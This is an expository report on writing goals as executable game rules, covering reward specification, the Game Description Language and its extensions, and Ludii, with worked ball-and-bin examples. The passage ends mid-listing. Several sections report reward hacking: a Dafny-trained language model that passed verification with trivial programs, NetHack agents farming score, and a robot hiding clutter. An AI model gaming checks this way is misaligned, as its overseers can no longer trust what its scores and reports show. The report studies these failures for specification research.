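# Human goals written as executable game rules: expressiveness, verification and specification errors

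## Goals, rewards and game rules: the basic concepts

Reward specification means stating a goal in a form that a machine can score. It matters most in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A designer supplies a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score, and the program moves towards whatever behaviour earns the highest total. The rules of a game are a specification of this kind. They fix what the players may do, what follows from each move, when play ends and what each outcome is worth. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have written such rules in formal languages that a computer can run, and some now use the same method for goals that people set themselves. Getting such a program to reward what the person had in mind is usually harder than getting it to run, and the difficulty appears even in very small requests.

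### Putting the ball in the bin

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put the ball in the bin. A person would simply do it, but before a machine can score the result, somebody has to decide which objects count, which actions the robot may take, when to check the result, and how much each outcome is worth. For example, the room may hold a golf ball and a beach ball, and the beach ball may not fit in the bin. The table applies three defensible scoring rules to the same five one-minute attempts.

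| What the robot does | 1 point if the ball is in the bin when time runs out | 1 point each time the ball enters the bin | 1 point if a thrown ball comes to rest in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the ball over and lets go | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Throws the ball in, and it stays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Throws the ball in, and it bounces out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drops the ball in and lifts it out, ten times over | 0 | 10 | 0 |
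| Lays the bin on its side and nudges the ball in | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right rule depends on the person's purpose. For tidying a room, the end-of-time rule is close, though it may need a clause about leaving the bin upright. For a throwing game, that rule is wrong because it rewards carrying the ball to the bin. Counting entries seems natural if the player has many balls, but with only one ball it gives the highest reward to behaviour nobody wanted.

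Schiffel and Thielscher (2014), in *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information*, state that any complete game description must provide the names of the players, the initial position, the legal moves and their effects, and the criteria for ending and winning. The initial position is easy to forget. If the ball starts in the bin, the end-of-time rule gives a full score to a robot that never moves.

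### The vocabulary

A *state* describes everything relevant at one instant, here the positions of the ball, the bin and the robot, and whether the ball is moving. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a given state, such as opening its gripper. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an attempt, which researchers commonly write as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ). Each row of the table describes one trajectory. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and it is the only part of this set-up that learning changes. For every state, the policy gives an action or a probability for each possible action. For example, part of a policy might be "If you are holding the ball over the bin, let go."

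A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to a state and an action, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … over the attempt. Because the rewards are summed, a reward function can favor speed even if the designer never mentions it. Suppose an attempt lasts one minute, with ten instants to the second, and the designer gives 1 point for every instant the ball is in the bin. A robot that finishes after five seconds collects 550 points, while one that takes fifty seconds collects 100.

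A *reward program* is code that reads a whole trajectory and returns a score. The throwing rule needs one because a snapshot of a ball in a bin does not show whether anyone threw it, unless the designer has added that fact to the state. A programmer could write the rule in a general language such as Python, using coordinates and velocities, or in a *domain-specific language*, whose vocabulary covers only one subject. For games in a room, that vocabulary would include words for holding, throwing, "in" and "on". *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) presents such a language for games that participants in an experiment invented. Any language made for writing game rules is called a *rule language*.

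The *intention* is what the person wants from the behaviour, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specification* is the reward and the rules under which the robot pursues it, written in executable form. A *specification error* is any difference between the intention and the specification.

It makes sense to count the rules of the room as part of the goal, because the cases are hard to sort otherwise. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of machine learning systems doing unexpected things. Many are examples of reward hacking, in which a system finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They divide those cases into flawed scoring and insufficiently constrained environments, but acknowledge that the border is fuzzy because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task. The robot that lays the bin on its side could go in either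 class, since a designer could either deduct points for it or bolt the bin to the floor.

### From intention to specification, and from specification to behaviour

Turning an intention into the robot's behaviour takes two steps. Someone writes a specification, and then an optimiser, the learning algorithm that adjusts the policy to raise the score, produces behaviour from it. Either step can lose part of the intention, and the remedy depends on which step lost it.

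The familiar kind of error occurs when part of a goal is lost in writing it down as a reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, and a robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter. The robot may end up hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. In doing so it would be optimising its reward correctly, and a stronger optimiser would only hide things more thoroughly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that subtle errors can give unacceptable results even for one person with fixed and well-defined preferences.

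A robot may fail to do what its specification rewards because the optimiser is too weak, so it never finds the bin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a more interesting failure, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal although its specification is correct. Suppose that the end-of-time rule is exactly what the person wanted, and that the bin stood in the same corner throughout training. A policy of taking the ball to that corner earns full marks. If the bin is then moved, the robot still carries the ball to the old corner, and the reward program would correctly give it zero.

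Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same two causes but attributes goal misgeneralization to a specification that leaves too much open. Both descriptions fit the robot in the corner. Its reward program contains no mistake, but its training left open whether the goal was the bin or the place where the bin stood. In this report, "specification" means the written program, so the loss occurs between specification and behaviour. Rewriting the reward will not repair it, though more varied training might.

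An older DeepMind scheme names the layers on either side of these steps. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini described it in the first post of the company's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced on LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. According to Analytics India Magazine, they distinguished an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint that builders actually use) and a revealed specification (the behaviour).

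Someone who sees only the robot's behaviour may be unable to tell which step failed. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that, when told to trot forward, may learn to pull itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. It then earns a high reward for forward motion without trotting. They call the distance between the intended and the learned behaviour the behavioral gap, and define it as the discrepancy between a trajectory and what the user meant, averaged over the trajectories the trained policy produces. The gap covers failures in both steps, but nobody can compute it during the search for a better reward, because the discrepancy is a judgement in a person's head.

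Sadikoglu and colleagues therefore use a model that watches video in place of the person, and they check the results against measurements from the simulator. The two can give very different results. On the trotting task, the video model rated their method at 4.67 out of 5 and an older method, Language2Reward, at 4.61. On a measure that combines survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, the two methods scored 86.8% and 9.8%. Measuring the gap requires another specification, which can also be wrong.

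### Correct as a program, faithful to the intention

Checking that a specification is correct as a program is different from checking that it captures what its author meant. Engineers call the first *verification* and the second *validation*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as giving grounds for believing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?") and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned ("did I build the right system?").

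An experiment in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) shows how much the answers can differ. Tan trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier can prove that a program satisfies a formal contract, and used the verifier's result as the main source of reward. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read some of the programs. In a task named Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0 and passed verification. In another task, about the area of a farm, the contract contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called that function.

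The proofs were valid. Tan examined only five logged tasks, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts, but a follow-up experiment suggests that the share was not small. Tan filtered a wider collection of 2,334 tasks, keeping the 1,149 whose contracts were faithful, non-trivial and did not reveal too much of the solution. Training on those tasks reached a best held-out score of 24.7%. Some of the drop in score must come from the tasks being harder.

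In the ball game, the counterpart to Cowbell Packing is a reward program that returns 0 for every trajectory. It always halts, never crashes and never produces a negative score, so it passes any check for those properties, but it gives a ball in the bin the same score as a ball on the roof. Conversely, a program that divides successful throws by attempted throws may express exactly what the players care about and still crash if somebody plays a round without throwing.

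### Why games are a useful test, and a lenient one

The request about the ball relies on background knowledge at every point, which game rules are not supposed to do. According to Schiffel and Thielscher, a player needs no background knowledge to play an unfamiliar game from rules written in the Game Description Language (GDL), the rule language developed at Stanford. Anything missing from such a description is therefore a fault in the description, even if it is common knowledge.

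Many games are also written both as prose for people and as code for machines, so the two versions can be compared. The rule files of Zillions of Games, a commercial program for playing board games and puzzles, typically contain both an explanation for the human player and the rules that the computer executes. If two people disagree about whether the code permits a move, they can try the move in the interpreter, the program that executes the rules. This settles what the code permits and leaves only the question of whether the prose was meant to allow the move. Games can be simulated with little computation, often faster than real time, which is a large part of their appeal to reinforcement learning researchers.

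Games are a lenient test of whether goals can be written as programs, because a game is a goal that somebody has already made scorable. Success with games may therefore be weak evidence about goals that nobody has made scorable. Davidson and colleagues required every invented game to include a scoring system, arguing that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. That is true, but the whole difficulty is then deciding what counts as achievement. The researchers also acknowledge that not all goals are equivalent to games, and that it is not obvious how to turn "I want to do well in school" into a well-formed program.

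Even in games, the score can be a poor measure of the player's goal. Dharna and colleagues discuss NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that a learner rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of going after the amulet.

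### From chess-like games to human goals

Modern work on machine-readable rules began with a complaint about chess programs. In *METAGAME*, Pell (1992) imagined a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unknown game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for each win. Pell thought the field of computer game-playing could offer this researcher very little advice unless a champion program for the game already existed, because in most projects people, rather than their programs, had done the interesting analysis.

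Pell proposed a contest in which programs would receive the rules of new games and play them against each other. A publicly available generator would produce the games from a known class, beginning with symmetric chess-like games. Pell preferred a generator to human inventors partly because competitors would otherwise have to guess what the inventors might think up. In the doctoral work that followed, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), Pell justified the contest by arguing that strong play under these conditions is evidence that the program, and not its designer, has analysed the game.

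Zillions of Games, by Jeff Mallett and Mark Lefler, brought the idea to the general public in 1998. Buyers could write their own rule files, and by November 2017 its website held 2,577 of them by 462 authors. Academic rule languages spread more slowly. According to Schiffel and Thielscher, Gala, a language from the 1990s, was only ever used as the front end to one system for computing optimal strategies. They suspect that its close ties to the programming language Prolog put others off. GDL arrived in 2005 with the first general game playing competition held by the artificial intelligence society AAAI, which offered a $10,000 prize. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit the contest with renewing interest in general approaches to game playing.

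All of these projects started from known rules. If a rule file described chess incorrectly, someone would correct it against those rules, but the research question was how well a machine could play. In 2024, Davidson and colleagues asked instead whether programs can represent the goals that people make up. They adapted their language from one for stating planning problems, and their interpreter follows a trajectory step by step and awards points as a player meets the conditions.

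Language models have begun to write reward specifications. In systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, and in the work of Sadikoglu and colleagues, a user types a sentence like "walk forward with a trot gait", a language model turns it into reward code, which the user need not read, and reinforcement learning uses that code to train the robot.

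## How the Game Description Language states rules and payoffs

A game description in GDL is a logic program, which is a list of facts and rules for deriving more facts. Its lines can be in any order, and during play the interpreter derives everything it needs from them.

A fact such as `at(ball, floor)` names a relation and the things it relates. A rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right, separated by `:-`, which means "if". For example, `legal(robot, drop) :- true(at(ball, hand))` means that the robot may drop the ball if the ball is in its hand. The sign `&` means "and", and `~` means "not". A word that begins with a capital letter is a variable, and the rule holds for any value the variable can take. Most competitions use a notation that puts the operator first, in which the robot rule is written `(<= (legal robot drop) (true (at ball hand)))`.

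An author could also define a game by listing every position and every move between positions, but only if the game is tiny. Chess has more than 10³⁰ positions, but its rules fill about four pages of GDL, according to *Game Description*, a set of lecture slides on general game playing.

### The keywords

GDL reserves a few words, which mean the same in every game.

| Keyword | Meaning | What it depends on |
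|---|---|---|
| `role(R)` | R is a player | Nothing; it never changes |
| `init(F)` | F holds at the start | Nothing; it never changes |
| `true(F)` | F holds now | The interpreter supplies it |
| `does(R, M)` | R now makes move M | The interpreter supplies it, once R has chosen |
| `legal(R, M)` | R may now make move M | `true` |
| `next(F)` | F will hold after this move | `true` and `does` |
| `terminal` | The game is over | `true` |
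| `goal(R, N)` | The current state is worth N to R | `true` |
| `distinct(X, Y)` | X and Y are different expressions | Nothing; it is built in |

`true` and `does` may appear in a rule's conditions but never in its conclusion, so a rule cannot change the present state and can only contribute to the next one. In turn-taking games, every player still moves at every step, but a player waiting for their turn has only one legal move, which does nothing.

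The language's original specification explained the keywords informally. In 2009 Schiffel and Thielscher, in *Specifying Multiagent Environments in the Game Description Language*, gave them an exact meaning. Let G be the game description, S the set of facts that hold now, and M the moves that the players have chosen. The interpreter adds `true(f)` to G for every fact f in S, and a `does` fact for every move in M. The next state consists of everything that `next` then yields:

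S′ = { f : G ∪ Sᵗʳᵘᵉ ∪ Mᵈᵒᵉˢ ⊨ next(f) }

For a game with rules G, the initial state is { f : G ⊨ init(f) }, the set of all facts f for which G entails init(f). Legal moves, endings and payoffs follow from G and Sᵗʳᵘᵉ alone, where Sᵗʳᵘᵉ is the current state S with each fact f written as true(f).

GDL restricts its rules because every state must have exactly one set of consequences. For instance, no relation may depend on its own negation, and a variable in a negated condition must also occur in a condition without negation. The line `goal(robot, 0) :- ~true(at(B, bin))` breaks the second restriction because `B` occurs only in a negated condition. A reader could take the line to mean that the robot scores 0 when no ball is in the bin, or when at least one ball is somewhere else.

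Each payoff is a whole number from 0 to 100, with 100 the best, and belongs to a state. A description may yield a value in every state, but only the value in the final state counts. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, for example, both players already have 50, because neither has a line. The robot therefore gains nothing extra by finishing early, as it would if reward accumulated at every instant. To reward only throws, the author would have to add a fact such as `thrown` to the state, with one rule that creates it when the robot throws and another that preserves it until the end.

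Strass (2026), in *Game Description Language*, lists two further keywords from later versions of the language. A game's writer uses `base` to declare in advance every fact that could be part of a state, and `input` to declare every move a player could make. The game below uses only the older keywords.

### The ball and the bin as a GDL game

This game uses the end-of-time rule, which gives the payoff if the ball is in the bin when time runs out. The robot has four moves, and on each one it can grab the ball, drop it into the bin or wait.

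```
role(robot)

init(at(ball, floor))
init(step(1))

succ(1, 2)
succ(2, 3)
succ(3, 4)
succ(4, 5)

legal(robot, grab) :- true(at(ball, P)) & distinct(P, hand)
legal(robot, drop) :- true(at(ball, hand))
legal(robot, wait)

next(at(ball, hand)) :- does(robot, grab)
next(at(ball, bin)) :- does(robot, drop)
next(at(ball, P)) :- does(robot, wait) & true(at(ball, P))
next(step(N)) :- true(step(M)) & succ(M, N)

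terminal :- true(step(5))

goal(robot, 100) :- true(at(ball, bin))
goal(robot, 0) :- ~true(at(ball, bin))
```

GDL has no built-in arithmetic, so the `succ` lines define how to count. The step counter ensures that the game ends, since the robot could otherwise wait forever.

The room is much simpler than a real one. The robot cannot lay the bin on its side, because no rule makes that move legal. Every drop succeeds, because a move in GDL has only one possible result. Describing a ball that sometimes bounces out would require GDL-II, the extension for chance and hidden information that Schiffel and Thielscher describe.

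### Running the game by hand

The `init` lines give an initial state of two facts, `at(ball, floor)` and `step(1)`. The interpreter marks both as `true` and finds the legal moves. The robot may grab the ball because the ball is at `floor`, which is distinct from `hand`. The robot may not drop the ball, since it is not holding one. It may always wait.

If the robot grabs the ball, the interpreter adds `does(robot, grab)` and goes through the `next` rules. The rule for grabbing yields `at(ball, hand)` and the rule for the counter yields `step(2)`. The other two do not apply. If the robot then drops the ball and waits twice, the states are as follows.

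| Move | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `at(ball, floor)`, `step(1)` |
| `grab` | `at(ball, hand)`, `step(2)` |
| `drop` | `at(ball, bin)`, `step(3)` |
| `wait` | `at(ball, bin)`, `step(4)` |
| `wait` | `at(ball, bin)`, `step(5)` |

At `step(5)` the game is over and the robot gets 100. The value was already 100 after the robot dropped the ball, but the robot could still have lost the 100 by taking the ball out again.

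When the robot grabs the ball, the ball leaves the floor, even though no line of the program removes it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) describes two features of GDL that explain this. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any fact that the interpreter cannot derive is false. After each move, the interpreter also discards the whole previous state and replaces it with the newly derived facts. No rule yields `at(ball, floor)` for the state after the grab, so that fact is now false.

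For a ball that has moved, this is convenient. A ball that has not moved needs a rule to keep it where it is.

### The ball that disappears

In the program, that rule is the third `next` line. If the author forgets it and the robot makes the same four moves, grabbing and dropping still work, and the ball is in the bin after two moves. When the robot then waits, no remaining rule yields any fact about the ball, so the new state contains only `step(4)` and gives the ball no location. The game ends after another wait, and the robot gets 0 even though it put the ball in the bin as the author wanted.

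The interpreter reports no error, because GDL allows a state without a ball. A human reader can easily miss the omission too. The remaining lines put the ball in the hand when the robot grabs it and in the bin when the robot drops it, and people assume that a ball in a bin stays there.

Deleting the persistence rule also changes which behaviour is rewarded. The full program allows 16 sequences of four moves, and 7 of them earn 100. Without the rule, 5 sequences remain, because a robot that has lost the ball can only wait. The only one that earns 100 is grab, drop, grab, drop. A robot trained on this program would learn to take the ball out of the bin and put it back, and an observer might well blame the training. The same sequence also earns 100 in the full program, so replaying it there would not expose the mistake.

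Standard checks would not expose the error either. The broken game still ends after four moves, the robot always has a legal move, and the game can be won, so it meets the requirements for a well-formed description in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025). If the author had forgotten `succ(4, 5)` instead, the counter would vanish after the fourth move and the game would never end. Standard checks are designed to catch that failure.

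Experienced authors make this mistake. In the slides of *Game Description*, the commentary on tic-tac-toe correctly says that a marked cell keeps its mark, but the rule printed beside it applies only when a player marks that same cell again, which is illegal. If White puts an x in the corner and Black then marks another cell, the x disappears. The corner does not become blank again, so neither player can use it for the rest of the game. The board never holds more than one mark, so nobody can complete a line, and every game ends after nine moves with 50 points each. The slides work through a match by hand but stop after one move, before any mark has to persist. Strass gives a correct version of the rule and warns that authors must write persistence out explicitly.

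A missing persistence rule is sometimes intentional. Schiffel and Thielscher describe a game on a five-by-five grid in which two guards chase a fugitive, who can escape through any of three exits. No `next` rule covers the move of leaving, so an agent who leaves drops out of the state, just as the ball did. The omission is deliberate, since the rules that end the game and set the fugitive's payoff test whether the fugitive is still on the grid. A tool that flagged every vanishing object would also flag the fugitive, and only someone who knew the disappearance was intended could dismiss the warning.

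The same program starts the fugitive in the wrong place. The prose description puts it in the corner at (5,5), but the code puts it at (1,5), which is one of the exits, so the fugitive can leave on its first move and collect 100. The code is valid GDL, and the authors present it as a correct description of the game.

An author can also make facts persist when they should not. Suppose the third `next` line lacked its condition about waiting and read `next(at(ball, P)) :- true(at(ball, P))`. After a grab, the ball would be in the hand and still on the floor. After a drop, it would be on the floor, in the hand and in the bin. Once in the bin, the ball would always count as being there, so the robot would get 100 even if it lifted the ball out before the end.

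The need to state what an action leaves unchanged is part of the *frame problem* in artificial intelligence, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Rules that state this take care to write and time to compute. When a player marks one cell in tic-tac-toe, the interpreter must derive the contents of the other eight again. In *Solving the Inferential Frame Problem in the General Game Description Language*, Romero, Saffidine and Thielscher (2014) automatically translated persistence rules into rules for what stops being true, which made computing new states significantly faster in most of the competition games they tried.

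*General Game Playing* (Genesereth, 2024) uses a newer notation in which a rule gives only the changes that a move makes, so rule writers don't need persistence rules. The robot's grab would become `grab :: at(ball, P) ==> ~at(ball, P) & at(ball, hand)`, and waiting would need no rule for the ball. The ball would no longer disappear for lack of a persistence rule, but a rule writer could forget `~at(ball, P)`, which removes the ball from its old place, and it would again be in two places at once. The newer notation is probably still safer for a room full of objects, since most moves leave most objects unchanged.

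### Names carry no meaning

To the interpreter, `bin` is a string of characters. It has no link to bins. As Świechowski and colleagues point out, authors choose all names outside the reserved vocabulary, and two descriptions with different names can represent the same game. The author of the ball game could write `dax` for `robot`, `wug` for `at`, `fep` for `ball` and `zorp` for `bin` throughout. The main payoff line would then read:

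`goal(dax, 100) :- true(wug(fep, zorp))`

The game would still allow 16 sequences of moves, and the same 7 would earn 100. Numbers outside the payoffs are ordinary names as well. For example, the 3 in `step(3)` comes after 2 only because a `succ` line defines it as the successor of 2.

Competition organisers commonly replace the names in game rules with nonsense words so that programmers cannot build in special treatment for familiar ones. In the example from *Game Description*, players receive tic-tac-toe rules that mention a `welcoul` and a `dukepse`. Researchers have also scrambled names to test whether language models follow the rules or rely on what the words suggest.

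The rules depend on the author using each name consistently. If the drop rule puts the ball in `bin` and the payoff rule looks for it in `basket`, the robot can never earn 100, although a person would see that both words mean the same thing. The keyword `distinct` does not help. It compares spelling, so `distinct(bin, basket)` holds even if the author means a single container.

The slides contain errors of this kind too. Their one-page listing of the complete rules of tic-tac-toe names the players `white` and `black`, but the rules for sitting out a turn apply to `x` and `o`, so `black` has no legal move on the first turn. The rule for Black's marks also writes the digit 0, while the payoff rules check for the letter o, so Black could never win. Readers who know the game will probably correct both mistakes without noticing, because they know that White plays x and can guess that the zero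 stands for o.

Good names make a program easier for people to check, but they can also make it look more faithful than it is. Replacing `drop` with `throw` everywhere in the ball game's program would make it read like a throwing game, but no payoff would change, and nothing in the program would distinguish a throw from a drop.

### What a payoff leaves to the author

The line `goal(robot, 100) :- true(at(ball, bin))` gives the robot a payoff of 100 when the ball is in the bin, but GDL has no way to express why someone wants it there. A person who wants a tidy room and a person who wants the ball out of a dog's reach could both write this line.

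The reason matters once the game changes. Suppose the author adds an open box beside the bin. The person who wants a tidy room would probably accept a ball in the box, but the dog owner would not. The existing program gives a payoff of 0 for either person's goal, because the box is not `bin`. A comment explaining the purpose could help a later author, but it would not affect play because the interpreter skips comments.

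The author must also choose a number for each outcome. In tic-tac-toe, a draw is better than a loss and worse than a win, but GDL requires a figure for it, usually 50. A player that maximises its average payoff will then be indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. If the author writes 90 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but the player will give up a draw only for a better than 90% chance of winning. An author cannot specify only that a draw ranks between a win and a loss, and whatever number they choose will affect how the player treats risk.

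## What rule languages can express, and at what cost

The version of GDL described so far can state the rules of chess, but not those of backgammon or poker. It covers finite games in which every combination of moves has exactly one result and all players see the whole position. This excludes features such as dice, hidden cards and the private negotiations of Diplomacy, as Thielscher (2010) notes in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*.

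### Chance and private information

Thielscher's extension, GDL-II, adds two keywords. `random` is an extra player who picks among its legal moves with equal probability. `sees(R, P)` means that player R receives the information P after a move.

Suppose the ball bounces out of the bin one time in three. In the ball game, the author would replace the rule for dropping with these lines:

```
role(random)

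legal(random, land(1))
legal(random, land(2))
legal(random, land(3))

next(at(ball, bin)) :- does(robot, drop) & does(random, land(1))
next(at(ball, bin)) :- does(robot, drop) & does(random, land(2))
next(at(ball, floor)) :- does(robot, drop) & does(random, land(3))
```

The random player moves at every step, but its choice matters only when the robot drops the ball. Two of its three moves have the same effect, which is how GDL-II expresses unequal chances.

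The second keyword changes a default. In original GDL, every player learns of every move automatically. In GDL-II, players learn only what the `sees` rules give them, so the robot will not find out that the ball has bounced unless the author adds another line:

`sees(robot, bounced) :- does(robot, drop) & does(random, land(3))`

With this line, the best policy succeeds eight times in nine, because a robot whose first drop fails has time to pick the ball up and try again. Without it, the best policy succeeds two times in three, because a robot that cannot tell whether the ball is in the bin gains nothing by dropping it a second time. The payoffs are the same in both versions.

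Forgetting a `sees` rule can turn one known game into another. Chess in GDL-II needs two of them, one for each player, to show them their opponent's moves. Thielscher points out that leaving these rules out gives Kriegspiel, a chess variant in which players cannot see their opponent's moves.

The payoff rules in Thielscher's main example, a card game, contain a more ordinary mistake. Jane and Rick each receive a card and either bet everything or fold. If both bet, the player with the higher card should earn 100 and the player with the lower card 0. But the rule that assigns the 0 uses the same variable for both cards and does not require the two players to be different people. It therefore applies to anyone who bets on a card below an ace, so a player who wins with a king gets both 100 and 0.

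### Goals about what another player knows

Suppose the robot should put the ball in the bin without a guard knowing. GDL-II can describe what the guard sees, but its payoff rules cannot refer to what the guard knows. GDL-III, which Thielscher defined in *GDL-III* (2017), adds the keyword `knows` for this purpose:

```
binned :- true(at(ball, bin))

goal(robot, 100) :- binned & ~knows(guard, binned)
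goal(robot, 0) :- ~binned
goal(robot, 0) :- knows(guard, binned)
```

A player knows something if it is true in every course of play that the player cannot tell apart from the actual one. A player cannot tell two courses of play apart if the player's moves and the information received are the same in both. If the guard sees only the robot picking up the ball, the guard cannot tell "grab, drop, wait, wait" from "grab, wait, wait, wait", and the robot earns 100 for the first. If the guard can also see when the robot's hand is empty, the guard knows the ball is in the bin, because the rules let the robot drop it nowhere else. The robot then earns 0, even though no `sees` rule mentions the bin.

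An author could try to imitate this in GDL-II by adding a fact such as `guardSawDrop` to the state, but would have to foresee every way the guard might work out the answer. In GDL-III, the author writes only what players can see and do, and the interpreter derives what they know.

`knows` assumes perfect memory and faultless reasoning, so a guard who has all the evidence but has not put it together still counts as knowing. It therefore cannot express what "without the guard knowing" means to someone who only wants to get past a distracted guard. Checking is also limited, because no algorithm can decide for every GDL-III game whether it ends, although a step counter like the one in the ball game still guarantees an ending.

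### Every finite game has a description

Game theorists usually write down a finite game in *extensive form*, a format that can represent any such game. It is a tree whose nodes are the points that play can reach and whose branches are the moves. The tree shows who moves at each node, with "Nature" making the chance moves according to given probabilities, and what each player receives at each end point. It also groups nodes that a player cannot tell apart into *information sets*.

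*The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* (Thielscher, 2011) proves that GDL-II can describe, move by move, any extensive-form game with a finite tree and rational chance probabilities. Conversely, every GDL-II description that always terminates defines an extensive-form game.

The proof of the first part is a recipe for turning any tree into GDL-II. Every node gets a name, and the state of the game is just the name of the current node. The original ball game, with four moves and no bouncing, has a tree of 31 nodes. The description begins at `s0`, where move 1 is to grab the ball and move 2 is to wait:

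```
role(robot)
init(s0)

legal(robot, 1) :- true(s0)
legal(robot, 2) :- true(s0)
next(s1) :- true(s0) & does(robot, 1)
next(s2) :- true(s0) & does(robot, 2)
```

The other nodes follow the same pattern until play reaches an end point. For example, "grab, drop, wait, wait" leads to `s18`:

```
terminal :- true(s18)
goal(robot, 100) :- true(s18)
```

To model a chance node, the recipe gives the random player several moves with the same effect, as in the bouncing game. To model hidden information, it uses `sees` to send a player a numbered label after a chance move. Nodes the player cannot tell apart share a label, which carries no other information.

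The description is faithful to the tree because the state always contains exactly one node, and the legal moves at that node match its branches one for one. Every complete play therefore follows a path through the tree, and players can follow every path. The number of duplicate moves gives each chance branch its correct probability. A player can use the labels and memory of earlier moves to tell two nodes apart exactly when the tree puts them in different information sets.

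A tree may contain payoffs such as −1 or 0.5, but GDL uses whole numbers from 0 to 100, so an author may have to rescale and round the tree's payoffs.

A similar theorem holds for Ludii, a system from Maastricht University for modelling the world's traditional strategy games. Its language consists of ready-made game concepts, called *ludemes*, such as "board", "piece" and "slide". *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) proves that the language can represent every finite extensive-form game, including games with chance and hidden information.

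Because Ludii is built around boards and pieces, the proof represents the game tree as a board. The board contains one copy of the tree for each player and one more for the true state of play. A piece that no player can see moves along the extra copy, and markers on each player's copy show every node the game could be at, as far as that player can tell. Players move by selecting a numbered point, because selecting the destination itself could reveal where the hidden piece is.

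*Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for the new language it introduces, again with fractional probabilities. An earlier language from the same university in Wrocław, presented in *Regular Boardgames* (Kowalski, Mika and colleagues, 2017), is universal only for finite games without chance or hidden information.

### What universality does not provide

A universal language can still require long descriptions. The original version of the ball game takes 17 lines of GDL, and the tree version takes 94. If the game lasted twenty moves, the original version would grow to 33 lines, while the tree would have more than two million nodes. Thielscher acknowledges that the construction is about as large as the game tree and offers it only as a proof of principle. Soemers and colleagues call their encoding somewhat convoluted and do not recommend it for most real games.

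The tree version is also almost impossible to read. It has no terms for the ball or the bin, and a reader would have to trace the moves back to the start to find out why `s18` is worth 100 points.

The theorems also do not help with choosing the payoffs, because the recipe starts from a tree that already has them. Someone must first decide what each of the ball game's 16 endings is worth, and the recipe copies those numbers into the program. If that person gave 100 points to an ending they did not want, the program would also give it 100 points.

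The tree is itself a simplification. A real ball can be in infinitely many positions, so whoever writes the rules must first decide which positions, moves and moments to distinguish. Thielscher says the theorem does not cover games played with physical objects or open-world games, and gives Scrabble as an example of the latter.

Universality is a weak reason to prefer one rule language to another. *Ludii* (Piette, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) quotes a remark by Tom Schaul and co-authors that any programming language is already a game description language. In practice, rule languages differ in how easily people can write, read and run a game.

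### Tic-tac-toe in GDL and in Ludii

This is a complete description of tic-tac-toe in GDL, with `b` for a blank cell:

```
role(x)
role(o)

index(1)
index(2)
index(3)

init(turn(x))
init(cell(Row, Col, b)) :- index(Row) & index(Col)

legal(x, wait) :- true(turn(o))
legal(o, wait) :- true(turn(x))
legal(Who, mark(Row, Col)) :- true(turn(Who)) & true(cell(Row, Col, b))

next(turn(o)) :- true(turn(x))
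next(turn(x)) :- true(turn(o))
next(cell(Row, Col, Who)) :- does(Who, mark(Row, Col))
next(cell(Row, Col, Old)) :- true(cell(Row, Col, Old)) & distinct(Old, b)
next(cell(Row, Col, b)) :- does(Who, mark(R, C)) & true(cell(Row, Col, b)) & distinct(Row, R)
next(cell(Row, Col, b)) :- does(Who, mark(R, C)) & true(cell(Row, Col, b)) & distinct(Col, C)

line(Who) :- true(cell(Row, 1, Who)) & true(cell(Row, 2, Who)) & true(cell(Row, 3, Who))
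line(Who) :- true(cell(1, Col, Who)) & true(cell(2, Col, Who)) & true(cell(3, Col, Who))
line(Who) :- true(cell(1, 1, Who)) & true(cell(2, 2, Who)) & true(cell(3, 3, Who))
line(Who) :- true(cell(1, 3, Who)) & true(cell(2, 2, Who)) & true(cell(3, 1, Who))
open :- true(cell(Row, Col, b))

terminal :- role(Who) & line(Who)
terminal :- ~open

goal(Who, 100) :- role(Who) & line(Who)
goal(Who, 0) :- role(Who) & role(Other) & distinct(Who, Other) & line(Other)
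goal(Who, 50) :- role(Who) & ~line(x) & ~line(o)
```

In Ludii, the same game looks like this:

```
(game "Tic-Tac-Toe"
  (players 2)
  (equipment {
    (board (square 3))
    (piece "Cross" P1)
    (piece "Disc" P2)
  })
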